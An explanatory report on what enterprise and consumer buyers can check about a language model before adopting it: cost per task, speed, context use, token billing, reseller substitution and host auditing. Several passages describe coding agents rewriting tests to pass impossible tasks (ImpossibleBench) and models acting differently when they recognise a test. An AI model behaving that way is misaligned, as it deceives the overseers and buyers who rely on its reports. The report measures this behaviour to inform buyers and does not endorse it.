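# What enterprise and consumer buyers can verify about a language model before adopting it

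## What evidence does a buyer have before adopting a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs on very large collections of text, then train them further to follow instructions and answer questions. Companies and individuals pay to use them for writing, translation, programming, customer service and many other tasks. A buyer usually has to choose among several models, at different prices, before seeing how any of them performs in daily work.

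Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Vendors commonly charge by the token, at a higher rate for text the model produces than for text the customer sends. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the instructions, any documents the user supplies, the conversation so far and usually the reply. If all this doesn't fit, the customer's software must cut or summarise something.

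Most customers don't get a copy of the model. The provider runs it on its own computers, and the customer's software sends requests to a network address, called an endpoint, and gets replies from it. An agent is a language model that can act as well as write. The model picks a step (run a program, search a folder, send an email), the surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks the next step. An agent can delete a file that a chatbot could only suggest deleting, so a buyer of agents has more reason to care how the model behaves.

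### Routes of purchase and kinds of evidence

The same model can reach a buyer in several ways, and the choice affects how much the buyer can find out.

- A consumer app with a free tier is the easiest to try. Anyone can put questions to it within minutes and pay nothing. But the company behind the app decides which model replies, what hidden instructions it receives and when to change either, so good replies last month are weak evidence about next month's.
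- The developer's own endpoint comes with a price list, technical guides and usually a choice of named versions. The customer's programmers can send it thousands of test requests automatically. They still see only requests and replies, and nothing of what happens in between.
- A cloud platform, such as those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, offers models from several developers, often under a contract the customer already has. That makes side-by-side comparison easier. It also puts a second company between developer and buyer, and a speed that the developer measured on its own machines need not hold on someone else's.
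- A reseller passes requests on to a host of its choosing, sometimes whichever is cheapest at that moment. The buyer may save money but loses some assurance about model identity: whether the model answering is the one in the offer, in the same version and numerical precision (hosts can store a model's internal numbers with fewer digits to save money).
- With a finished product that has a model inside it, a help-desk tool for instance, the buyer may never learn which model that is. Even a buyer who knows the name can make only limited use of the model's published scores, because the product's maker has added instructions, tools and filters of its own. The buyer can try the product, and learns about the product.
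- Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, for anyone to download and run. A buyer of these "open weights" (the price is often zero) can freeze the version, test in private for as long as the budget lasts and even examine the internals. The cost and speed then depend on the buyer's own hardware, so there is less to look up in advance.

Along any of these routes the evidence available before adoption comes in six kinds.

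| Evidence | What it consists of | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A charge per token, per user or per month | The vendor; for open weights, the buyer's own hardware bill |
| Speed | The delay before a reply starts and the tokens per second after that | The vendor, outside measurement firms, or the buyer with a simple script |
| Context length | The size of the context window in tokens | The developer, though a host may set a lower limit |
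| Benchmark scores | Results on standard sets of tasks | Developers, university groups and independent testing organisations |
| Documentation | Technical guides, terms of use and the system card, which is the developer's report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and known problems | The developer, sometimes with contributions from outside testers |
| Trial use | Free use, or a pilot: a limited deployment on the buyer's own tasks | The buyer |

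Trial use is the only kind of evidence that the buyer always produces, and even then the vendor supplies the model being tried. Regulation shapes some of the documentation. For example, the European Commission's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models includes a Model Documentation Form where they can record the information required by the EU's AI Act. A common form makes it harder for providers to leave a subject out, but they still write the answers themselves.

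### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Much of this evidence concerns capabilities, or what a model can do. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Researchers often call this a "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Some dispositions are stylistic, such as a tendency to give long answers. Others, such as honesty and staying within authorised limits, are alignment-relevant, meaning they affect whether the model does what its users and developer legitimately want.

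Suppose a company gives a coding agent a faulty program and a set of tests, which are short automatic checks that the program must pass. The agent may be able to repair the fault, but it may also be inclined to rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. Whether it repairs the program or rewrites the tests, the screen shows that the tests passed, and a manager who looks only at the screen can't tell which it did.

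*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures a model's inclination to take shortcuts separately from its skill. It uses tasks from two established coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, with the tests altered to contradict the written description. Its instructions tell agents to put the description first and not to modify the tests. An agent that obeys must fail, so every pass involves a shortcut of some kind. GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks in one SWE-bench version and 2.9% in the corresponding LiveCodeBench version. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so these rates are no guide to the models now on sale.

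A result about instructions is probably less dated. Zhong and colleagues tested agents on another set of impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, using four wordings of the instructions that ranged from loose to strict. GPT-5 took shortcuts in more than 85% of cases under the loosest wording and in 1% under the strictest, which told the agent to stop and point out any flawed test. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the rate under the strictest wording was still 33%. The wording made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original, solvable tasks, so a buyer comparing ordinary benchmark scores would not have noticed its effect on cheating. A vendor's figure for how often a model cheats means little without the instructions that produced it, which is also why the definition of a disposition has to include the words "under certain conditions".

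Two studies suggest that a buyer can't infer good conduct from a high capability score, although they don't fully agree on how capability and conduct are related. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents under pressure with dangerous tools within reach, reports that general capability is largely unrelated to safe conduct. On the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although within Anthropic's Claude family the newer models cheated less than an older one.

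There is a more formal difference too. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the usual statistical model of test-taking, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a disposition they multiply two such curves:

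P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the model's position on a scale such as risk aversion, l and u are the lowest and highest positions that suit the task, and A adjusts the height so that the peak is 1. The model is most likely to succeed midway between l and u, and its chances fall on both sides. For example, one of the four dispositions in their experiments is readiness to answer when unsure. A model with too much of it makes things up, while one with too little declines questions it could have handled. A ranking therefore suits capabilities much better than dispositions, because the buyer would need to know both where a model sits on the scale and which range the work calls for. That range presumably differs between a brainstorming tool and a tax adviser.

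Measurement of models' propensities is at an early stage. The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity, but has no scale for staying within authorised limits. They used one model to write the test questions, each with a target band, and another to judge the bands without seeing the targets. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of the questions and came within one step at both ends on 83.2%. This tested the questions but did not place any AI system on the scales. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU code calls on providers to examine propensities as well as capabilities as sources of risk, and gives the tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) as an example. That chapter of the code applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

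### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated a distinction he had drawn in 1970 between search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, such as the style of a dress, and experience qualities, which a buyer can determine only afterwards, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase" (quoted in Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014, *Credence Services*). Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain that the term has since acquired two senses. In one, the customer doesn't know what he needs, like a car owner who has to trust the mechanic's diagnosis.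 In the other, the customer knows what he wants but can't observe whether he got it, like a buyer of canned tuna who can't tell from the contents whether the fishermen used dolphin-friendly methods.

Like most products, a language model has search, experience and credence qualities. Its price per token is a search quality, which the buyer can read on the price list. Its fit to the buyer's own tasks is an experience quality. A law firm finds out whether the summaries are good by using them for a while, though a pilot can provide some of that experience before adoption. How the model behaves when nobody is observing it is a credence quality, like the fishing method. If an agent reconciles a company's accounts overnight and the books balance in the morning, it may have traced the errors or adjusted an entry to make the totals agree. Like the car owner, a customer with no programmers on staff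 can see that the software runs, but not whether the model wrote ten times more code than the job required.

The classification matters because different things keep sellers truthful about each kind of quality. Buyers can usually catch a false claim about a search quality by inspecting the product. For experience qualities, Nelson argued, the buyer's main power is to refuse to buy again, which is little help against a fault the buyer never detects. Dulleck and colleagues ran laboratory markets with 936 participants, in which customers did learn whether their problem had been solved. Even there, letting customers recognise sellers from earlier dealings had little effect on market efficiency.

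Research on AI purchasing has so far tended to study the easier case, in which buyers can observe a product's quality after using it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market in which some AI systems are "lemons", the economists' term for bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones. In that market, even a simple label with partial information can reduce harmful adoption, provided that low-accuracy labels reliably flag the lemons. But the simulated consumers also learn how accurate a system is by using it. If a model's conduct stayed hidden even after use, buyers would have only the label to judge it by.

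### Whether a check is possible, affordable and relevant

"Expensive to judge" is a loose standard, and so is "cannot be evaluated in normal use", which Lantzy and colleagues also quote from Darby and Karni. A quality could fit either description because no one can check it or only because a particular customer can't afford the check. For language models, it helps to ask separately whether anyone could check a claim, whether the particular buyer could afford to, and whether the result would bear on the model's dispositions.

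The evidence that is easiest to check often reveals little about a model's dispositions. Anyone can look up a token price for free, but it reveals nothing about honesty. Anyone with access to an endpoint can rerun a large coding benchmark, but this may cost a small firm more than it wants to spend, and the firm would learn mainly about capability. A test like ImpossibleBench does give evidence about a disposition. Its code is public, so a company with programmers could run it on a model it is considering and learn how that model behaves with those instructions and tools. Someone choosing between two phone apps has no practical way to do the same. A promise that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching is even harder to verify. A company can record everything an agent does and read the records later, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the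 records don't establish whether it believed it was unobserved.

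## Can a buyer check price, speed and context length?

Price, speed and context length are only partly search qualities. A buyer can read the published rates and limits on a web page before spending anything, but cares more about what a finished job will cost, how long it will take and how much text the model can use well, which are harder to look up.

### Price per token and cost per task

A buyer can't work out the cost of a job from the price list alone, because the cost also depends on how many tokens the job takes. Many current models work towards a solution in reasoning tokens before they answer. Providers usually bill these tokens at the output rate and often hide them from the customer, so a buyer may be charged for thousands of reasoning tokens to get a one-line answer.

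In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) calculated what share of the bill goes to reasoning tokens. They multiplied the number of reasoning tokens in each benchmark run by the output price, then divided by the total cost of input, reasoning and answer. In runs with reasoning switched on, the median share was 94.7% at late May 2026 prices. The share should be lower for jobs with a long input and little to work out, such as finding a date in a contract.

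Customers can often choose how much reasoning a model does, through settings such as "medium" and "xhigh". Higher settings use more tokens, so the bill grows even though the price per token stays the same. Wani and colleagues score each setting against a non-reasoning model, dividing the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which token use rises. Five extra points for five times the tokens gives a score of 1. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 1.33 at medium effort to 0.30 at xhigh, although its accuracy rose by 1.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no improvement on a set of 198 hard science questions when it moved from high effort to the maximum. Its accuracy fell by 1.7 points, which is only about three questions and may be chance.

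*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on the same 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science, and counted every token of output. It priced the output at May 2026 rates from OpenRouter, a reseller. In the table below, the price per million tokens and the cost per correct answer were calculated by dividing the paper's figures.

| Model and effort setting | Price per million output tokens | Average tokens per question | Accuracy | Output cost of 200 questions | Cost per correct answer |
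|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | $30 | 4,692 | 86.0% | $28.2 | 16 cents |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | $30 | 13,271 | 90.0% | $79.6 | 44 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | 28,582 | 84.5% | $142.9 | 85 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $25 | 7,481 | 83.0% | $37.4 | 23 cents |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | $15 | 3,177 | 82.0% | $9.5 | 6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | $0.87 | 72,626 | 80.0% | $12.6 | 8 cents |
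| DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) | $0.28 | 83,585 | 82.5% | $4.7 | 3 cents |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $2.35 | 26,178 | 67.5% | $12.3 | 9 cents |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $0.15 | 116,222 | 21.5% | $3.5 | 8 cents |

The two Claude models have the same token price and nearly the same accuracy, but the older one cost almost four times as much to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro's token price was about 17 times lower than GPT-5.4's, but it used 23 times as many tokens, so it cost more to run. It also got slightly fewer questions right. A low token price can still save money. DeepSeek V4 Flash used even more tokens than V4 Pro but cost the least per correct answer of any model in the table. Moving GPT-5.5 from medium to xhigh added $51.40 to the cost and produced eight more correct answers, or about $6.40 for each additional one.

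The two Qwen models show how the sums work. If p is the price per token, T the average number of tokens per question and a the accuracy, then

cost per correct answer = pT / a.

The small model uses about 541,000 tokens (116,222 / 0.215) for each correct answer, and the large one uses about 39,000 (26,178 / 0.675). Because the small model needs roughly 14 times as many tokens, it saves money only if its price per token is more than 14 times lower. At the prices Du and colleagues used, the small model's was nearly 16 times lower, so it cost about a cent less per correct answer.

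That saving leaves out the cost of wrong answers. The small model got 157 questions wrong and the large one 65, and somebody has to find and fix those errors. If each error costs more than about 0.3 cents to find and fix, the large model is cheaper overall. A person's time costs far more than that, so for work that people have to check, accuracy will usually matter more than the token price.

The gaps in the table are probably wider than a typical buyer would see, because Du and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which models' token use differed most. The costs also leave out input tokens, which matter more for someone using a model to summarise long reports than for someone asking it to solve maths problems.

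The size of a token also varies somewhat between vendors. Each model family has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the same paragraph may be 900 tokens with one and 1,000 with another. When Du and colleagues ran several mainstream tokenisers over one model's complete output, the totals differed by at most 10%. That is small compared with a fourfold difference in verbosity, but it can change the result of a close comparison. The check covered only the kind of text found in maths, coding and science answers.

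Companies mostly seem to choose models without doing these calculations. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed a dozen enterprise teams about choosing models for agents and found that they default to large, widely used ones and overspend. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a small program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it correctly. It got 78.3% of test requests right, against 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. But they trained it on more than 77,000 requests that they had already run through every model and graded. Few buyers have that kind of data, but most can divide the bill for a trial batch of their own work by the number of results they accepted, which gives the cost per accepted result.

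### The number of tokens on the bill

A customer can check the total on an invoice by multiplying the token count by the listed price, but checking the count itself is much harder. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Asked for the oldest city in the world, a model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could charge double by reporting four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would see the same word.

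The token count is a credence quality, because the customer can't fully verify it even after paying. The customer might run the model's published tokeniser over the reply and compare the result with the billed count. This would catch crude inflation, but a model can produce the same text through different splits, and a provider could publish one tokeniser while using another. The check also doesn't work on hidden reasoning, because the customer has no text to count. If hidden reasoning makes up 95% of a bill, the customer can check at most the other 5%.

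Providers could be required to disclose how probable each token was when the model produced it, which could make an unlikely split such as "Da-ma-s-cus" stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Their simple algorithm splits some tokens and reports the result only if the model could have picked every token under its sampling rule. On a small Llama model, it inflated bills by up to 11.2% under a permissive rule that excludes only the least likely 1% of continuations, and by 0.28% under a stricter rule that excludes the least likely 10%. These tests used more randomness than most business applications need, and the method paid off only at such high settings.

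They propose charging by the character instead. A reply of 2,000 characters would cost the same however the provider splits it into tokens, and the customer can count the characters. They prove that if a pricing rule adds up a price for each token and gives the provider nothing to gain from misreporting the split, it must charge by the character. To keep its average profit margin, a provider would multiply its token price by its average number of tokens per character. For example, at $10 per million tokens and a quarter of a token per character, the new price would be $2.50 per million characters.

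If customers paid by the character, providers would lose money on some replies, especially in languages other than English, where a token tends to cover fewer characters. Providers could still make their models wordier, and this pricing wouldn't protect customers who never see the model's reasoning.

Artola Velasco and colleagues show, on models they ran themselves, that providers have the opportunity and a motive to inflate token counts, but they don't present evidence that any provider does so. A large provider would risk its reputation and breach its own terms for a gain of a few percent. A small host competing on price may be more tempted. If it cuts its token price by 20% and reports 25% more tokens, it earns the same from each reply while looking cheaper than its honest rivals. A buyer who compares the total cost of a finished batch instead of token prices is largely protected, because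 the total already includes the inflated count.

### Speed

The delay before a reply starts is called the time to first token, and the rate after that is the output speed. Together they give a rough estimate of the wait:

total time = time to first token + tokens generated / output speed.

Reasoning complicates both terms. The first token may be part of the model's hidden reasoning, so a user can see nothing until long after the model has started. Comparing only tokens per second can also mislead a buyer, because the number of tokens matters as much as the speed. If both models generated 100 tokens per second, the average answer in the *OckBench* test would take 75 seconds from Claude Opus 4.7 and nearly five minutes from Claude Opus 4.6.

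Tail latency is the wait in the slowest cases, usually given as a percentile. If the 99th percentile is ten seconds, one request in a hundred takes longer than that. This hardly matters to someone who asks an occasional question, but an agent that makes 50 requests in a row has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one such delay (1 − 0.99⁵⁰, if the delays are independent). A product can therefore be slow even when its median latency is low.

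Buyers don't have to rely on the vendor for speed figures. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and the services that host them, publishes speed measurements, and a programmer can write a timing script in an afternoon. Both methods measure real requests to an endpoint, but the results depend on when and where the test ran, the length of the input and the level of traffic.

Traffic affects speed because a host runs many customers' requests on the same chips at once. On a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, Wani and colleagues measured a total of 44,400 tokens per second from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B across all requests in progress. If 400 requests shared that output equally, each would get 111 tokens per second. With twice as many requests, each would get a smaller share, and new ones might have to queue.

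Hosts have a financial reason to keep their machines busy. Wani and colleagues put the cost of running that server at $0.142 per million tokens, against a cloud price of $3.60 for the same model, but this assumes a busy machine, and the cost per token doubles at half the workload. (All three work for Lenovo, which sells servers, so the comparison with cloud prices suits their employer.) A buyer who tests one request at a time on a quiet evening may therefore see a much faster service than 200 employees will see on a Monday morning. A useful test sends as many simultaneous requests as the business will, with inputs of realistic length, at the time of day the business will use the service. Even this test can't show whether a host gained speed by serving a cheaper version of the model.

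### Context length

A buyer can easily confirm the size of the context window by sending a document of known length and seeing whether the endpoint accepts it. This test doesn't show whether the model can make good use of a document that long, and performance often falls well before the input reaches the limit.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 tokens (8K) to a million (1M), doubling the length at each step. The tasks include finding planted items in a long text, combining scattered facts, answering questions about documents and understanding large bodies of code. For each ability they draw a curve of score against length and take its average height:

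average score = Σ Δᵢ · [s(ℓᵢ) + s(ℓᵢ₊₁)] / 2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀),

where s(ℓᵢ) is the score at the i-th length and Δᵢ is the distance to the next one. An overall score then combines the averages for different groups of tasks in a way that penalises a model for being weak in any group.

The models' overall scores were 24.3% lower on average when the test covered lengths up to 1M tokens than when it stopped at 128K. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, at 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 with its reasoning switched off had the largest, at 60.5%. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 falling from fourth to eighth. Newer models have since replaced many of these, so the method is more useful to a buyer today than the ranking.

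GPT-5.2's average score for retrieval, or finding planted items, fell from 88.21 on inputs up to 128K tokens to 47.31 on inputs up to 1M. The second average includes lengths up to 128K, which make up about 12% of the range. Without them, the average is about 42. But the model averaged 97.96 over the full range at learning a task from examples in the input, so a single "effective context length" would be misleading. A company that wants to search a million tokens of correspondence and one that wants to sort messages using thousands of examples could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about GPT-5.2.

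When an input was longer than a model's advertised limit, Huang and colleagues' test software cut out the middle. Some of the decline therefore comes from text that the model never received, which a buyer could have predicted from the specification. The rest comes from poor use of text that did fit. The 24.3% figure combines both effects, and the researchers warn that results beyond 128K mix them.

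Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) give better evidence, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, that longer input lowers performance even within the advertised window. They took short problems, put the necessary information at the start and the question at the end, and inserted irrelevant text in between. In a separate check, they asked the models to recite the information word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, a small Llama model could recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions. Performance also fell when they replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces, and when they blocked the model from attending to the filler at all. That last result leaves the distance between information and question as almost the only remaining explanation.

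The five models' performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even within the context lengths their developers claimed. Results for the commercial models were mixed. When the filler was blank spaces, GPT-4o's score fell seven points on school maths problems and didn't change on simple sums, while Gemini's score on the maths problems rose. These models are now old, and current ones may well cope better. Still, a model that finds a sentence in a huge document may not reason from it as well as it would on a short page. This weakens a common demonstration, in which a vendor hides one sentence in such a document and the model finds it. A partial remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant passages and then answer from the copy, which improved GPT-4o's results on one long-context test by up to 4%.

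Agents make long inputs more common, because an agent can fill its context window with its own output. If the software keeps everything the model has written, each step adds to the input of every later step. After 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the model has written 50,000 tokens and reread about 1.2 million. Some providers discount repeated input, but the buyer still pays for it. The model also does its last steps with the longest input, so a trial on five-step jobs is a poor guide to the cost or quality of the fiftieth step.

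### Price, speed and the model's dispositions

A buyer can learn little about a model's dispositions from its token price, speed or context length. For example, a context test can show that a model missed a clause on page 400 of a contract, but not whether the model would report that it had lost track of the document.

If buyers choose by price and speed, developers have some reason to train models for brevity, which may reduce how much the models check their work. Checking takes tokens and time. A coding agent that reruns the tests after its last change costs more and finishes later than one that skips them, and usually both deliver working code. *OckBench* reports that training with a length penalty cut a small model's average output on maths problems from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.5%. The test scored only final answers, so it doesn't show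 whether the missing text was repetition or checking. *OckBench* acknowledges that developers could over-optimise for an efficiency score read in isolation, and recommends using its own score alongside tests of reliability and safety.

How a buyer pays may matter too. A provider that charges by the token earns more when the model writes more, whether or not the extra text is useful, while one that charges a flat monthly fee saves money when the model writes less. Subscribers to a consumer app have no token count that would show the change. This argument rests on incentives, and direct evidence that price pressure has made any model less careful would be much more persuasive. Short output doesn't prove carelessness, since Claude Opus 4.7 came within 1.5 points of its predecessor's accuracy with about a quarter of the tokens. A buyer has to look at the steps a cheap agent took to tell whether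 it is efficient or skips its checks.

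## Is the buyer getting the model that was advertised and tested?

A buyer who reads that a model scored 90% on a benchmark, or whose staff liked it in a pilot, usually assumes that the same model will answer next month's requests. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) split any claim about a hosted model into two parts. The first is that somebody tested a system and found that it had some property, and the second is that later users of the same name reach the same system. For ordinary software, a hash can confirm the second part, because it is a short code computed from a file's contents and changes if the file does. But a hosted model's name directs requests to a service made up of weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings, software and chips, and the provider can change any of these and keep the name.

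A buyer can end up with something other than the tested model in three ways. The seller may deliberately supply a cheaper model, the host may run the right model badly, or the developer may change the service later. In all three cases the buyer still gets fluent replies under the expected model name.

### Resellers that substitute another model

The most detailed evidence of substitution comes from a grey market. OpenAI doesn't offer direct access to its models in China, Russia, Iran and some other places, so resellers sell access there, often at lower prices. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such resellers, whose endpoints appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers.

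Zhang and colleagues audited three resellers in depth, testing eight models at each. Their main tool, a fingerprint test, sends chosen questions to an endpoint and compares the replies with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed because their replies most resembled a different model's. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the test wrongly flagged correctly labeled ones 3% of the time. At that rate, false alarms would account for about one of the 11 failures.

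The researchers caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution, not proof, and doesn't establish the seller's intent, since a reseller's supplier may have deceived it. In their own tests, the two "GPT-5" endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below OpenAI's own on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse, so either the match was wrong or the resellers sent only some of the requests to a cheap model.

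A model that passed the fingerprint test could still perform poorly. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers, but its accuracy there on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% at Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The resellers' scores were within a point of each other, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier.

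In the audit's safety tests, the researchers disguised harmful requests to get them past the models' safeguards, then had another model score how harmful the replies were. With one disguise, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 at the official endpoint and about 0.67 through the resellers. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 at one reseller, a difference small enough to be noise. A safety test run through a reseller could make the official model look safer than it is, and a developer's published safety results may not hold for a reseller's customers.

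The audit found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. It left out both cloud platforms, such as Microsoft's Azure, and resellers that disclose where they send requests, so its failure rates don't apply to them.

### Hosts that run the right model badly

Well-known hosts can serve a model incorrectly by accident. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on AIME 2025 with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported median scores of 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. CompactifAI openly sells compressed models, so its customers had some warning, but Azure's customers had none. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version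 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which ignored the customer's effort setting and used medium for every request. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure had also reached 93.3%, while Amazon scored 80% and Google 83.3%.

Faults like this can do more damage to agents, which depend on tool calls, the fixed-format instructions that tell the surrounding software what to do. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On Moonshot's test, the company's own endpoint produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the engineer's installation produced 218. The main fault was that vLLM left out a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also threw away calls with slightly irregular labels. After repairs, the number of valid calls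 rose to about 1,000.

One remaining difference was that Kimi K2, on the repaired installation, sometimes called tools that the current request hadn't offered, such as one mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service prevents this with software outside the model. A buyer who tested only that service could have wrongly concluded that the model itself keeps to the tools it is given.

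In April 2026 Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests for checking hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced many of them to wrong settings, then found widespread differences between its own endpoint and other companies'. The verifier has six checks:

- A preliminary check that the host enforces the required settings. A host has to pass this before the other tests begin.
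- OCRBench, a five-minute test of whether image input works at all.
- MMMU Pro, which tests how the host prepares images for the model.
- AIME 2025, whose long answers expose memory faults and losses from reduced numerical precision that shorter tests miss.
- A tool-call test, which measures whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format.
- SWE-bench, a full programming test for agents. Moonshot hasn't published this part because it depends on a separate test environment.

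The whole evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. Some large companies could afford that, but most buyers would have to rely on the public leaderboard that Moonshot plans to maintain. Moonshot has good reason to be strict, since a bad host damages its reputation, but it also competes with the hosts for customers. None of the six checks compares honesty or refusals of harmful requests between hosts.

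### Testing whether two sources serve the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether an endpoint serves the expected model, using only the text of its replies. The buyer needs a trusted source to compare with the endpoint, such as a copy of the open weights on the buyer's own machine.

1. The buyer sends the same prompts to both sources several times, with the same settings. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, or 250 replies per source.
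2. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the buyer counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. These counts go into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

   D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)].

Here p and p′ are replies from the trusted source, q and q′ are replies from the endpoint, k is the number of matching positions and E means the average over pairs. If both sources serve the same model, replies from different sources should match at about as many positions as replies from the same source, and D should be near zero. If replies match at 12 positions on average within each source but at only 8 between sources, D is 12 + 12 − 16 = 8.
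3. Chance alone will produce some difference, so the buyer runs a permutation test. A program pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 1% of the random splits give a D as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% in detecting changes such as reduced precision. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. A flagged endpoint's output is different but not always worse. On a coding benchmark, the size of D was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy.

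Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest host could escape detection, for example by quantising the model (serving it at reduced numerical precision). They trained text classifiers to distinguish quantised models' replies from the originals', but these were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks didn't help much either. One Llama model scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge test and 77.84% after quantisation.

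A host could also easily defeat the equality test. When a host sent only a fifth of requests to the quantised model, the test flagged it about as rarely as it would flag an honest host. With smaller models, the test had little power even when every reply came from the quantised version, a less favourable result than Gao and colleagues'. For most work, a buyer needn't worry much about a change this hard to detect. A buyer who is concerned about rare behaviour has more reason to worry, because a change that affected one request in a thousand would barely show up in any of these tests.

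Researchers have since looked for methods that are harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending each prompt to the endpoint only once and ranking the reply among many from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The prompts can look like ordinary traffic, so a host would find it hard to spot the audit and switch to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with hosts that substitute another model only occasionally. It looks for a few replies that are very unlike the claimed model's, because occasional substitution produces these, while an honest host's unusual settings tend to shift all its replies a little.

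The need for a trusted copy is a serious limitation. Anyone with enough hardware can make one from open weights, but buyers of closed models such as GPT-5 can't. They can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's, as Zhang and colleagues did, but they can compare the developer's endpoint only with its own earlier replies.

### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware attestation. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't alter, and produce a signed record of the software and weights loaded there. The customer's software can check the signature. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, running the model this way lowered total output by 2.88% and raised the delay before the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

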